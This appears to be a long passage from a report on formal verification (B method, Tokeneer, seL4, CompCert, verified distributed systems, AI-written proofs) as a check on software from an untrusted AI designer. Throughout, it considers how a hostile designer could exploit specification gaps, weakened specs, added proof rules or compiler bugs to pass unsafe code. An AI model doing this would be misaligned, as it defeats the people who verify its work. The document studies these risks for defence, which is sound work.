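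Step 1 specifies the result the agent wants but not how to find it. Step 2 uses the first condition, `q*p <= b`, as a loop invariant and runs the loop until the second condition also holds. The invariant is true at the start, when q is 0. The loop adds 1 to q only after checking that the new q is affordable, so the invariant stays true. The unspent money, `b - q*p`, is the termination measure, because it falls by p each time and never drops below zero.

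Step 3 stores the unspent money in its own variable, r, so the program no longer has to multiply. The test `p <= r` means the same as the test in step 2, so both programs return the same q.

On the 8-bit machine that let the spending agent exceed its limit, the program in step 2 can also overspend. With a budget of 200 and a price of 150, it should stop after one item, but it computes 2 × 150 = 300, which wraps around to 44, and orders a second. The program in step 3 can't overflow like this because r only gets smaller and q never exceeds b. If the receiver includes the machine's arithmetic in the model, the designer will be able to prove that the program in step 3 is correct, but not the one in step 2.

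The receiver only has to write step 1. The designer supplies the rest, and the receiver can check the proofs without reading the intermediate versions. But step 1 must then include every requirement that matters to the receiver. Atelier B's *Intro to B method* (2023), training material for the main B tool, specifies an operation that sorts a table of ten numbers. Afterwards, each number must be at least as large as the next, and the developer may use bubble sort, quicksort or another method. The specification doesn't require the table to keep its original numbers, so a program that fills it with zeros is also a correct refinement. The receiver can't rely on an untrusted designer to avoid writing that program, as an honest programmer would.

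### The Paris Métro and Tokeneer

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 as the city's first driverless line. Its developers wrote over 110,000 lines of models in B for the safety-critical software, then translated them into 86,000 lines of Ada. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, reports that 27,800 statements had to be proved. People had to help with 8.1% of them, or about 2,250, which took 7.1 person-months, roughly 15 proofs per person per working day. That time doesn't include writing the models, and the proofs covered only safety-critical functions.

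CLEARSY, the vendor of the B tool, says that nobody has found a bug in the software since the proof was finished, either in testing or in operation. Its *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) adds that the software still keeps the line safe after more than 25 years. CLEARSY has an interest in saying so, but the software has been in daily passenger service since 1998. The hardware is also partly responsible for this record, because the developers combined B with a special processor design that detects execution errors.

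Proofs about trains depend on assumptions about the tracks. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* describes how Siemens had to check about 300 such assumptions for a metro in San Juan. The tool Atelier B ran out of memory on about 80 of them, so engineers checked those by hand and took about a person-month to find the faults. Another tool, ProB, later found exactly the same faults in a few minutes. Somebody has to repeat these checks whenever the network changes, even though the proof about the software stays the same.

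The B process also lets developers add their own proof rules when the tool gets stuck, a weakness that matters more when the designer is untrusted. Atelier B's training material describes one project with 23,000 statements to prove and 3,000 added rules. The software could prove 85% of those rules automatically, which left about 450 that needed some other justification. A receiver should accept no added rule without a machine-checked proof, for the same reason that it can't let the designer choose the axioms.

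Tokeneer is a smaller system with better records of the effort. It controls the door to a secure room by checking smartcards and fingerprints. The US National Security Agency (NSA) hired the British company Praxis to rebuild part of it, to test how much such development costs. Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software*, report that the team wrote a specification of about 100 pages in the formal language Z, refined it into a more detailed design, and then wrote the core in SPARK, a subset of Ada with annotations that tools can check. The core has 9,939 lines of Ada and 16,564 lines of annotations and comments.

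The project took 260 person-days over a year. Coding and proving the core took 75 of them, while requirements, specification and design took 96. Independent testers simulated a year of operation in a couple of weeks and found two omissions in the user manual but no faults in the core. Barnes and colleagues therefore reported zero defects in 2006, though they added that no one could be sure there were none. AdaCore's *Tokeneer*, a later page about the project, lists four defects found since delivery.

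Four defects in about 10,000 lines is very few, but someone receiving an untrusted design would need more than Tokeneer provided. Tools supported the proofs about the code, but people did the proofs about the specification and the design by hand. The testers sampled ordinary use and some rare situations, so their results give little evidence about faults that a hostile designer might hide. Barnes and colleagues left open whether the process would scale to very large systems and whether anyone outside Praxis could follow it.

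### What the restrictions cost a designer

Tokeneer gives a rough idea of the extra work. The team wrote the support software, which connected the core to simulated devices, in full Ada and to ordinary good standards, at 88 lines per person-day. They wrote about 46 lines of the core per person-day, not counting time spent on the support software. The two rates were similar during coding alone, so most of the difference came from other work. A designer that writes specifications and proofs quickly would lose less time.

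The effect on running speed depends on how the receiver enforces the restrictions. Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already fit his rule for recursion. Many of the others have equally fast versions that fit. He replaces quicksort, for example, with a tree-based method that makes exactly the same comparisons. He conjectured that such a version always exists, but he found Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor hard to express naturally. As a last resort, a designer can add a counter that counts down from an upper bound on the number of steps. If the receiver accepts termination measures, the designer can keep the fast algorithm but must prove that it terminates. Totality can also improve speed, because the order of evaluation no longer affects the result and the compiler can choose the most efficient order.

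The restrictions on architecture are harder to get around. In a total language, an agent can't simply search until it finds a plan. It has to stop after a set number of steps, report regularly that it is still searching, or come with a proof that a plan exists. Refinement requires a chain of steps that starts from the specification, and a designer that found its agent by trial and error or by training has no such chain. The designer would have to put the agent inside a program it can derive, such as one that checks each purchase against the budget. Tokeneer had a similar division, with 3,697 lines of support software outside the part that Praxis built to the stricter standard.

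## What did the proof of the seL4 kernel cover, and what did it cost?

An operating system's kernel has full control of the machine, so an error in it can invalidate every guarantee about the programs it runs, including a proved spending limit. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code (Heiser, 2026, *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*). A microkernel contains only the code that needs full control. It gives programs access to memory and processor time, passes messages between them and otherwise keeps them apart. File systems and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

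Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, wrote the microkernel seL4 for practical use. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the group finished proving seL4's functional correctness on July 29, 2009. Functional correctness means that everything the C code does agrees with a full specification of the kernel's behaviour.

The seL4 kernel was a hard test for formal proof because C lets a program compute with memory addresses and reinterpret the data stored there, and because the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on each other. The developers also wanted to match the speed of other kernels in the L4 family, and *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* reports that they did. The test was easier in another respect, because the same project designed the kernel and proved it correct, so it could change the code when a proof got stuck. A designer who has to supply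 a proof can also change the code to make it easier to prove correct.

### From the specification to the C code

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. They differ in how much they leave unspecified, for example about the scheduler, the part of the kernel that chooses which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor next.

| Description | How the scheduler chooses |
|---|---|
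| Abstract specification | it picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing |
| Executable specification | it searches queues sorted by priority, and threads of equal priority take turns |
| C code | it does the same search with pointers and arrays |

The developers proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. Each proof uses a relation R that says which states of the two descriptions correspond. Let s be a state of the more concrete description and σ a state of the more abstract one. For every possible step, the proof has to establish this:

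```
if R(s, σ) and the concrete kernel can go from s to s',
then the abstract kernel can go from σ to some σ' with R(s', σ')
```

If the C code and the abstract specification start in corresponding states, then by induction the C code never does anything the specification forbids. R must require the two states to be equal in everything that programs outside the kernel can see. In the model, those programs can make any change to the memory they have access to, so the theorem also covers malicious programs.

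The theorem implies much more than the memory policies of early proof-carrying code. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never follows a null pointer, never overflows in integer arithmetic and always returns from a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel. But the abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick the idle thread every time, so a kernel that never ran any program would also satisfy that part of the specification. The seL4 Foundation warns that proofs establish what people have stated, which may not be what they want.

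### Security and the compiled binary

Later proofs addressed part of this problem by showing that the specification ensures integrity, meaning that a program can't change data without permission, and confidentiality, meaning that it can't learn information without permission. In seL4, a program has permission if it holds a capability, a token that identifies an object, such as a block of memory, and the operations allowed on it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that these proofs took much less effort than the first proof because they could build on its specifications. Confidentiality still needed a separate argument because refinement doesn't always preserve it.

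Both theorems depend on the system's setup. If two programs are allowed to write to the same block of memory, the integrity theorem doesn't rule out one changing the other's data there. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a further proof, available for some configurations, that the program handing out capabilities at startup produces permissions that match a written description.

The 2009 proof covered C code, but a processor runs the binary that a compiler produces from it. The compiler was GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The project therefore added translation validation, in which a tool checks each compiled binary against the meaning that the earlier proof gave to the C code, so nobody had to prove the compiler correct. Klein and colleagues note that the result is not, strictly speaking, a single theorem in Isabelle, because the tool relies on automatic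 solvers. According to Trustworthy Systems, the tool works only if GCC optimises the code moderately.

### Which versions of seL4 have which proofs

Developers can build seL4 for many processors and with many options, but each proof covers only certain builds. The table below draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and adds two proofs completed this year by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification. The fast path is hand-optimised code that handles common messages between programs.

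| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, three other configurations | yes | none listed | none listed |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, complete since August 2026 | none listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, except the fast path | yes | yes, since 2021 |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | yes, since June 2026 | none listed | none listed |
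| 32-bit Arm with MCS | only the executable specification | none listed | none listed |
| 64-bit Intel | yes, except the fast path | none listed | none listed |

*The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) gives the date of the proof for the RISC-V binary. The foundation's list of configurations doesn't include that proof, so a receiver would have to check whether it still applies to the current code.

MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, in which vital and less important tasks share a processor. The MCS version of seL4 can limit a network driver to, say, 2 microseconds in every 10, so that the driver can't keep a control program from running. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* lists the remaining MCS proofs about C code as expected in the third quarter of 2027. All current proofs cover only kernels running on a single processor core, although multicore versions exist.

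### How the developers made the kernel provable

The developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional language, and translated it automatically into Isabelle as the executable specification. Then they rewrote it by hand in C for speed. Nobody has to trust either translation, because the proof is about the C code itself. Writing the kernel twice may have saved work, since the whole kernel took about 2.5 person-years to build, while an earlier team needed about 6 for a comparable one.

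Many design decisions removed something that would have been hard to prove. The kernel runs with interrupts switched off, except at a few chosen points in long operations, so its operations never run at the same time. Device drivers run outside the kernel, which also leaves memory allocation to outside programs, so the proof only has to show that the allocation mechanism works, not that those programs use it sensibly. In the C code, the programmers avoided function pointers, `goto` and taking the address of a local variable. For data packed into individual bits, they wrote a tool that generates the C code, its specification and its proof together.

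### Person-years and lines of proof

The published totals differ because they include different work. The seL4 developers break theirs down as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing, writing and testing the kernel, including both specifications | 2.5 |
| Proofs specific to seL4 | 11 |
| Research, proof tools and libraries for general use | 9 |
| Total | 22.5 |

The often-quoted 20 person-years include 11 for the seL4 proof and 9 for reusable tools and libraries, but not the work of building the kernel itself. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives about 25 for the whole project, which is probably the same total rounded more generously. The developers expected a similar kernel to take only 8 person-years with the existing tools, including 6 for the proof. The same kernel without any proof would have taken 4 person-years, according to a standard formula.

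The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and left out the 1,200 that start the system. It took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 for each verified line of C. Assuming 220 working days a year, the whole project produced fewer than two lines of C per person-day. Praxis produced about 46 lines per person-day for Tokeneer's core, though its proofs established much less.

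Conventional high-assurance software is expensive too. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. That would be $8.7 million for seL4, or $348,000 for each of the 25 person-years, which is probably more than a research group paid in 2009. Heiser's claim that the proof cost no more than traditional high-assurance engineering is therefore plausible, but the comparison is rough because the $1,000 figure is a rule of thumb and the proof's cost doesn't include certification. Heiser also thinks such an effort is worthwhile only for software that people can reuse as widely as a kernel.

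### What invariants and later changes cost

Most of the seL4-specific proof effort went into invariants. The developers proved about 80 of them, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. An invariant about the scheduler's queues takes a lot of work to prove because every other part of the kernel that writes to memory could break it, and the proof has to show that none does. The refinement from the abstract to the executable specification took almost three times as much effort as the refinement to C, and 80% of the effort on the first refinement went into invariants. Invariants therefore probably took around 60% of the seL4-specific work.

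The first refinement led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them to fix errors in algorithms or design. The second exposed 144 errors in the C code that testing, early use and automatic analysis had missed. A receiver should expect similar requests to change the specification and has to judge each one, because the designer could weaken the specification by changing it.

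Changing the kernel afterwards could cost far more in proof than in code:

| Change | Effort to design and write | Effort to prove again |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | not given | low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| One system call that combines several existing ones | 1 day | under 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
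| Reply capabilities, less than 5% of the code | not given | about 1 person-year |

Reply capabilities let a program answer a request efficiently. Verifying them took a year because they broke invariants that much of the existing proof relied on. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to how much work a new proof will take, and an agent that its designer updates every month could need a lot of new proof for small changes. The seL4 project has kept its proofs up to date for 17 years, and they have grown to more than a million lines in that time.

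### What the proof takes for granted

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code were correct. Translation validation removed the assumption about the compiler for the configurations it covers. According to Klein and colleagues, the assumptions that remained in 2014 concerned hardware, assembly code, start-up code and the management of caches, the fast memories where a processor keeps copies of data.

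If the start-up code leaves the kernel in a bad state, the proof's induction has no valid starting point. The assembly code saves and restores registers when the processor switches from one program to another, so an error there could pass one program's data to the next. The hardware also has to behave as described. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change value, and no proof about the kernel's instructions prevents that.

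Devices can also violate the proof's assumptions about memory. Many use direct memory access, so they read and write memory without going through the processor. A network card could overwrite the kernel if its driver gave it the wrong address. Some processors have a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, but according to the foundation's list of configurations, no current proof covers it. The receiver therefore has to trust either these devices and their drivers or the unproved code that restricts them.

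The confidentiality theorem covers only leaks that can occur in its model, and the model does not include time. A program might learn a secret from how long an operation takes, for instance because another program has pushed its data out of a shared cache. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that the model misses such timing channels.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of timing attack. Modern processors run some instructions before checking whether the program is allowed to run them. If it isn't, they discard the results, but traces remain in the cache, and an attacker can read them by timing memory accesses. Version 9.0.0 of seL4 added protection against both attacks on Intel-type processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases*. seL4 has no confidentiality proof for those processors, so the flaws didn't refute a seL4 theorem. Where such a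 proof exists, it doesn't rule out timing leaks.

### Defects found since 2009

The foundation says in *seL4 Proofs* that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of 1 to 3 errors per 1,000 lines, by which ordinary code of that size would contain roughly 8 to 23. The foundation is reporting on its own kernel, but it also publishes reports of defects in the rest of seL4, including serious ones.

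The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists two errors that could crash unverified configurations and a third that left old data in main memory after the kernel had cleared it in the cache. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes another crash in unverified support for virtual machines on Intel-type processors. Its *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) lists no security-relevant changes.

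Version 14 also fixed an error that Alison Felizzi found, and that Ryan Barry found independently during the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm. In rare circumstances, the kernel could undo a program's change to a virtual machine's timer. Proofcraft had already proved functional correctness for that configuration without exposing the error, so either the specification allowed this behaviour or it arose in a part that the proof assumes to be correct.

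Two defects from July 2026 affected verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates one of them critical. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough permissions could keep a capability to a block of memory that no longer had a valid address, then ask the kernel to clean the cache for that block. The kernel didn't check whether the address was still valid, so the processor faulted and the whole system crashed. Every earlier version had this error. The other defect could let one program's value in one register overwrite another program's when the processor switched between them.

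The foundation attributes both defects to assumptions, the first about caches and the second about switching between programs. In the original proof, the developers assumed that cache operations leave the C program's memory unchanged, and they warned that this is true only if the kernel uses those operations correctly. The model could not represent the fault, so the kernel could crash even though the theorem was true. The spending agent failed on the 8-bit machine for the same reason. The record of zero defects is therefore strong evidence about the 7,500 lines, but it does not guarantee that a machine running seL4 will never crash.

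Version 17.0.0, released after the August proofs, fixed more problems in unverified configurations and in unproved code within verified ones. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of them. Other people can also search the unproved parts for errors, so a receiver who relies on seL4 has good reason to test those parts separately.

### The helicopter exercise

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested how far a verified kernel can protect a system that is mostly unverified. Engineers moved the mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter onto seL4 and put its camera software in a virtual machine running Linux. Professional attackers started with control of that virtual machine but could not get out of it to interfere with the rest of the mission computer.

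Heiser dates the programme's final demonstrations to April 2017. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, DARPA invited participants to "steal this drone", and nobody managed to compromise the drone's seL4-based system. Heiser helped to create seL4 and has an interest in these results. Failed attacks can't show that no attack would succeed, but they do test the proof's assumptions as well as the theorem, since attackers can target the hardware or the start-up code as easily as the C code.

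The exercise worked because the engineers decided in advance what the camera software could access. If the flight software had contained an error, seL4 would have let it give the wrong command, because it had permission to control the helicopter. Similarly, the kernel can keep an agent with access to a bank account out of other programs' memory, but it can't check whether the agent's payments are sensible.

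### The size of an agent

The agent in the opening example had several million lines of code. Suppose it had 3 million, 400 times as many as the verified part of seL4. Heiser says that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If the specification grew in proportion to the code, the proof would take 160,000 times the 11 person-years for seL4, or nearly 1.8 million person-years. If the agent could be split into 400 independent modules of seL4's size, the total would fall to 4,400 person-years. Heiser calls this kind of calculation highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original one.

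These figures are extrapolations far beyond anything people have verified, and they assume that humans write the proofs. They also don't include the software the agent runs on. An agent that runs on Linux depends on millions more lines of code. A large language model also usually runs on many processors at once, whereas the seL4 proofs still cover only one core.

A receiver could require proofs of only the parts that enforce the rules. Heiser's group built LionsOS, an operating system that runs on seL4, from components that mostly have fewer than 500 lines of code each. Its driver for one network controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version. Early experiments suggest that automatic tools can verify such components one at a time, because seL4 restricts how they can affect each other. A component of this kind could enforce the spending limit and hold the only capability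 to send payments. The millions of lines that choose what to buy could then run without a proof in a virtual machine.

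## What did the CompCert compiler prove, and where were errors still found?

Suppose the designer proves that an agent's C code never exceeds the spending limit. A faulty compiler can still turn that code into a program that overspends, because the proof covers only the C code.

Appel's foundational approach avoids this problem by proving theorems about machine code, and the seL4 project checked each binary that GCC produced. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute INRIA, proved the compiler itself correct, so that one proof covers every program it compiles. Other projects still rely on unverified compilers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a verification tool that assumes the Clang compiler is correct. Its users have to make sure that another compiler, or other settings,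 won't change what their program does.

### What the theorem states

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, defines the observable behaviour of a program as its sequence of inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong if it reaches an operation that has no defined meaning. For a source program S and compiled code C, the theorem is:

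```
if the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error,
and no possible behaviour of S goes wrong,
then every behaviour of C is also a possible behaviour of S
```

This property, called semantic preservation, is a refinement, like the one between seL4's specification and its C code. C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order for evaluating the parts of an expression, so the compiled code may have fewer possible behaviours than the source. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show whether CompCert compiles the programs people need.

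The designer has to make sure the second condition holds. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, gives the example of a program that writes to `t[2]` when the array `t` has only the elements `t[0]` and `t[1]`. The theorem allows the write to hit unused space and do no harm, or to overwrite the address where the processor should continue after the current function, with unpredictable results. It also allows the compiler to leave out the write because nothing reads the value.

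Compilers do use this freedom. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) mentions a routine change to some C code that introduced an undefined operation. The compiler then turned a security check into an instruction that does nothing.

The designer therefore has to prove that the source code meets the specification and never goes wrong. Leroy shows that the compiled code then meets the specification too. CompCert's theorem covers all specifications, so the receiver has to check it only once. A weaker theorem would be enough for any single specification. For example, if a program only has to print a prime number, the compiler could replace 7 with 11. But the compiler's proof would then depend on the specification, and someone might have to redo it for every new one.

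The theorem doesn't cover everything a receiver might care about. Observable behaviour doesn't include how long the program takes to run, and in Leroy's model memory never runs out.

### How the proof of one pass works

CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each with its own proof. If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole series. One of the simplest passes, branch tunnelling, shortens jumps that lead only to other jumps. Take this fragment:

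```
1: if cost <= left goto 2, else goto 5
2: goto 3
3: goto 4
4: pay(cost)
5: stop
```

The pass changes line 1 so that it jumps straight to line 4. To prove this correct, one defines when a state of the source program matches a state of the compiled one. Here, both must have the same values in all variables and in memory, and the compiled program must be at the line where the source program's current chain of jumps ends. The proof then shows that they still match after every step of the source program. If `cost` is at most `left`, the two programs run like this:

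| Source program | Compiled program | Jumps the source still has to make |
|---|---|---|
| does the test, goes to line 2 | does the test, goes to line 4 | 2 |
| jumps to line 3 | stays at line 4 | 1 |
| jumps to line 4 | stays at line 4 | 0 |
| pays | pays | |

The compiled program may stay where it is while the source program jumps, but only a limited number of times. Without this limit, the proof would accept a compiler that replaced the endless loop `6: goto 6` with `6: pay(cost)`. The source program would keep jumping to line 6 and the compiled one would count as staying there, so the two would match forever, even though the compiled program would make a payment when run. The proof therefore needs a number that falls whenever the compiled program stays put, much as Turner's compiler would need a termination measure for `power`. The last column of the table shows this number. No such number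 exists for the endless loop, so the pass has to keep the jump.

This argument starts from the source program and shows that the compiled code can do whatever the source does. The theorem requires the reverse, that the compiled code does nothing else. Leroy derives the second claim from the first by proving that the assembly code is deterministic, meaning that it has only one behaviour in a given environment. A source program that never goes wrong has at least one behaviour, and the compiled code shares it, so the compiled code can't have any others.

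### Checking each output instead

A program can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers. Register allocation decides which variables share a register. Two variables can share one if the program never needs both values at the same time. Consider these lines:

```
left = limit - spent
if cost <= left:
    pay(cost)
    spent = spent + cost
```

The program doesn't use `left` after the test, so another variable can be stored in its register. But it still uses both `cost` and `spent`. If these two shared a register, the last line would add a number to itself.

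CompCert uses an unproved search program to propose a register allocation and a proved checker to accept or reject it. It splits the task this way because finding an allocation that uses few registers is hard, while the checker only has to make sure that no two variables needed at the same time share a register.

Translation validation applies the same idea to an entire pass or compiler. After each run, a validator compares the source with the output. Leroy proves that an unverified compiler with a verified validator gives the same guarantee as a verified compiler, if a failed check counts as a compilation error. When the check fails on a pass that only optimises, the pass can return the original code instead. If the validator is unverified, a successful check is evidence that the output is correct but doesn't prove it.

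Validation takes less work than proving the tool correct if checking a translation is much simpler than producing it. Leroy found it particularly effective for advanced optimisations, but less so for basic passes, which he proved directly. The validator has to run at every compilation, and it will reject some correct translations because no program can always decide whether two programs behave the same. In the extreme case, the compiler supplies a complete proof with each output and the validator only checks that proof. This is the arrangement between designer and receiver.

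Validation also helped seL4's developers avoid a mismatch between two proofs. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes Heiser on why compiling seL4 with CompCert would not have completed the chain of proof: CompCert's proof uses a different logic from the seL4 proofs, and the two might make different assumptions about what C programs mean. A receiver who combines a proof about source code with a proof about a compiler has to make sure both use the same definition of the language.

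### Cost, speed and use in nuclear plants

By 2009, CompCert had about 42,000 lines of Rocq, which had taken about three person-years to write. Roughly three quarters of the lines were proof and a seventh was the compiler itself. That is between five and six lines of proof per line of compiler, compared with 27 per verified line of C in seL4. Part of the difference is probably because Leroy wrote most of the compiler as functions in Rocq, so the proof didn't have to deal with pointers or with data that other parts of the program might change.

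The published speed comparisons come mostly from companies that sell the compiler. According to the vendor Indes, code from CompCert typically runs twice as fast as code that GCC produces without optimisation, and 20% slower than code from GCC's optimisation level 3. In another product sheet, Indes says the speed is comparable to GCC's level 1. The comparison with unoptimised code matters because, as Leroy notes, developers of safety-critical software sometimes turn optimisation off for fear of compiler errors. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes the engine manufacturer MTU Friedrichshafen, which calculated a worst-case processor load about 28% lower with CompCert than with its conventional compiler.

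The French company Framatome uses CompCert for systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. The standard for such software, IEC 60880, requires developers to guard against errors from translation tools. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome combines a check of the generated code with certified compilation. Engineers draw a diagram of ready-made blocks, such as one that adds two signals, and a generator turns the diagram into C code. A separate program checks that the code contains exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram, and that if a signal runs from one block to another, the code calls the first block before the second. CompCert compiles the code only after it passes these checks.

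Framatome guards against errors in the checking program by requiring that it share no source code with the generator. This is weaker than a proof, because two teams can misunderstand a diagram in the same way.

### Random programs against eleven compilers

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared checksums of the program's variables. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This method works only if the program has a single correct result, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C99 standard, along with 52 kinds of behaviour that the standard leaves to the compiler.

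Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 errors, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, which includes Clang. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

In CompCert, they found six errors of the silent kind, all in the unproved front end, which reads the source code. One of them made this function return 0 instead of 1:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
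  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller. But CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned, which made −1 the largest possible value. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

Two more errors came from a gap in the description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but that instruction has only 16 bits for a signed number, too few for one that large. The developers left this limit out of the description because they expected the assembler, the program that turns assembly code into machine code, to reject such numbers. The assembler did reject them, so no faulty program resulted.

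Yang and colleagues then tested a development version from early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no miscompiled programs. They found miscompilations in every other compiler they tested. Since they used the same method on all eleven, this is better evidence than a developer's own record. CompCert does fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer places for errors. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Csmith found two miscompilations in GCC and nine in LLVM even with optimisation turned off.

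Random testing can't show that no errors remain. Csmith's programs had no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the six years of testing provide no evidence about those features. The method would also miss an error that all compilers share, although Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

### Errors in CompCert since 2011

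Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the errors found in CompCert by 2022. None was in the verified parts. Two were in the front end's rules for interpreting C, and most of the others were in the last stage, where unproved code expands and prints the assembly instructions. For example, CompCert printed the arguments of a rarely used multiplication instruction in the wrong order. The routine for copying blocks of memory could produce wrong code on four processor families without warning.

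They also found errors that were harmless only by luck. Some descriptions of instructions left out registers that the instructions overwrite. CompCert never kept lasting values in those registers, so probably no program went wrong. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used them, proved it correct and still ended up with incorrect machine code.

Berard and Kreckel have since replaced the memory-copying routine in a variant called Chamois-CompCert. Framatome's diagrams lead to code that copies many small pieces of data, and CompCert's routine was slow at this. The new routine merges neighbouring copies, and a proved checker examines each merge. A proved method then expands the copies into ordinary instructions. This should make the code faster, and it leaves the receiver with less to trust.

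The remaining errors affect unusual code, so an honest programmer will rarely run into them. But a hostile designer could look for them and write an agent whose source code is provably safe but which CompCert miscompiles. The low error rate on random programs doesn't protect the receiver against this. Accepting only source code within a plain subset of C would help, and so would testing every instruction the compiler can print, as Monniaux and Boulmé recommend.

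### Three verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers have to keep shared data consistent even when messages get lost or machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications and ran the systems while a tool duplicated network messages and interrupted disk operations. They found 16 errors over more than eight months.

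| Where the error was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash could lose data |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program was correct |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once |

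Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the server so that it no longer recognised repeated requests. The changed server still passed verification. In a purchasing agent, the same gap could let a repeated message trigger a second payment. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission but didn't consider it an error, because they thought the application could handle repeated requests.

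One of Verdi's crashes happened in code from the verified part. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another server called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The proof didn't cover memory use, much as CompCert's proof uses a model in which memory never runs out.

None of the 16 errors was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although the team looked specifically for such errors. In four unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol errors in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total error counts, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. The same records suggest a limit to what a protocol proof can achieve, since protocol errors made up only about 2% of the 555 errors in the sample, while 70% of the 555 were in storage and management tools.

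In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objected that one should compare verified systems with systems on which people spent the same resources using other methods. The study doesn't allow that comparison, but it shows where to test. The faulty connecting code, tools and specifications typically came to only a few hundred lines, and automatic tests that the team wrote afterwards detect 13 of the 16 errors.

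Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol errors to redundancy. A verified component can violate its proved properties only if the code contains an error and the specification or verifier has a matching error that hides it. Developers are unlikely to make both errors by accident, but a hostile designer could write code that exploits a gap in the specification.

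## How far have AI systems lowered the cost of proofs?

Developers wrote the seL4 and CompCert proofs largely by hand, and few organisations can spend years of expert work on one program. The proof requirement is practical only if the AI designer can write the proofs itself. In 2026, researchers began publishing detailed accounts of AI agents writing such proofs under human supervision.

### A compiler pass proved in four days

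CertiCoq is a compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language, and its developers have proved much of it correct. One pass without a proof gives every intermediate result a name. For example, it turns `pay(total(items))` into:

```
x = total(items)
y = pay(x)
return y
```

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, asked Claude Code to prove that a compiler pass preserves a program's result. Claude Code is an Anthropic tool that lets a language model, here Claude Opus 4.6, edit files and run commands. It produced a 7,783-line proof in about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months to write a 5,294-line proof about a related pass.

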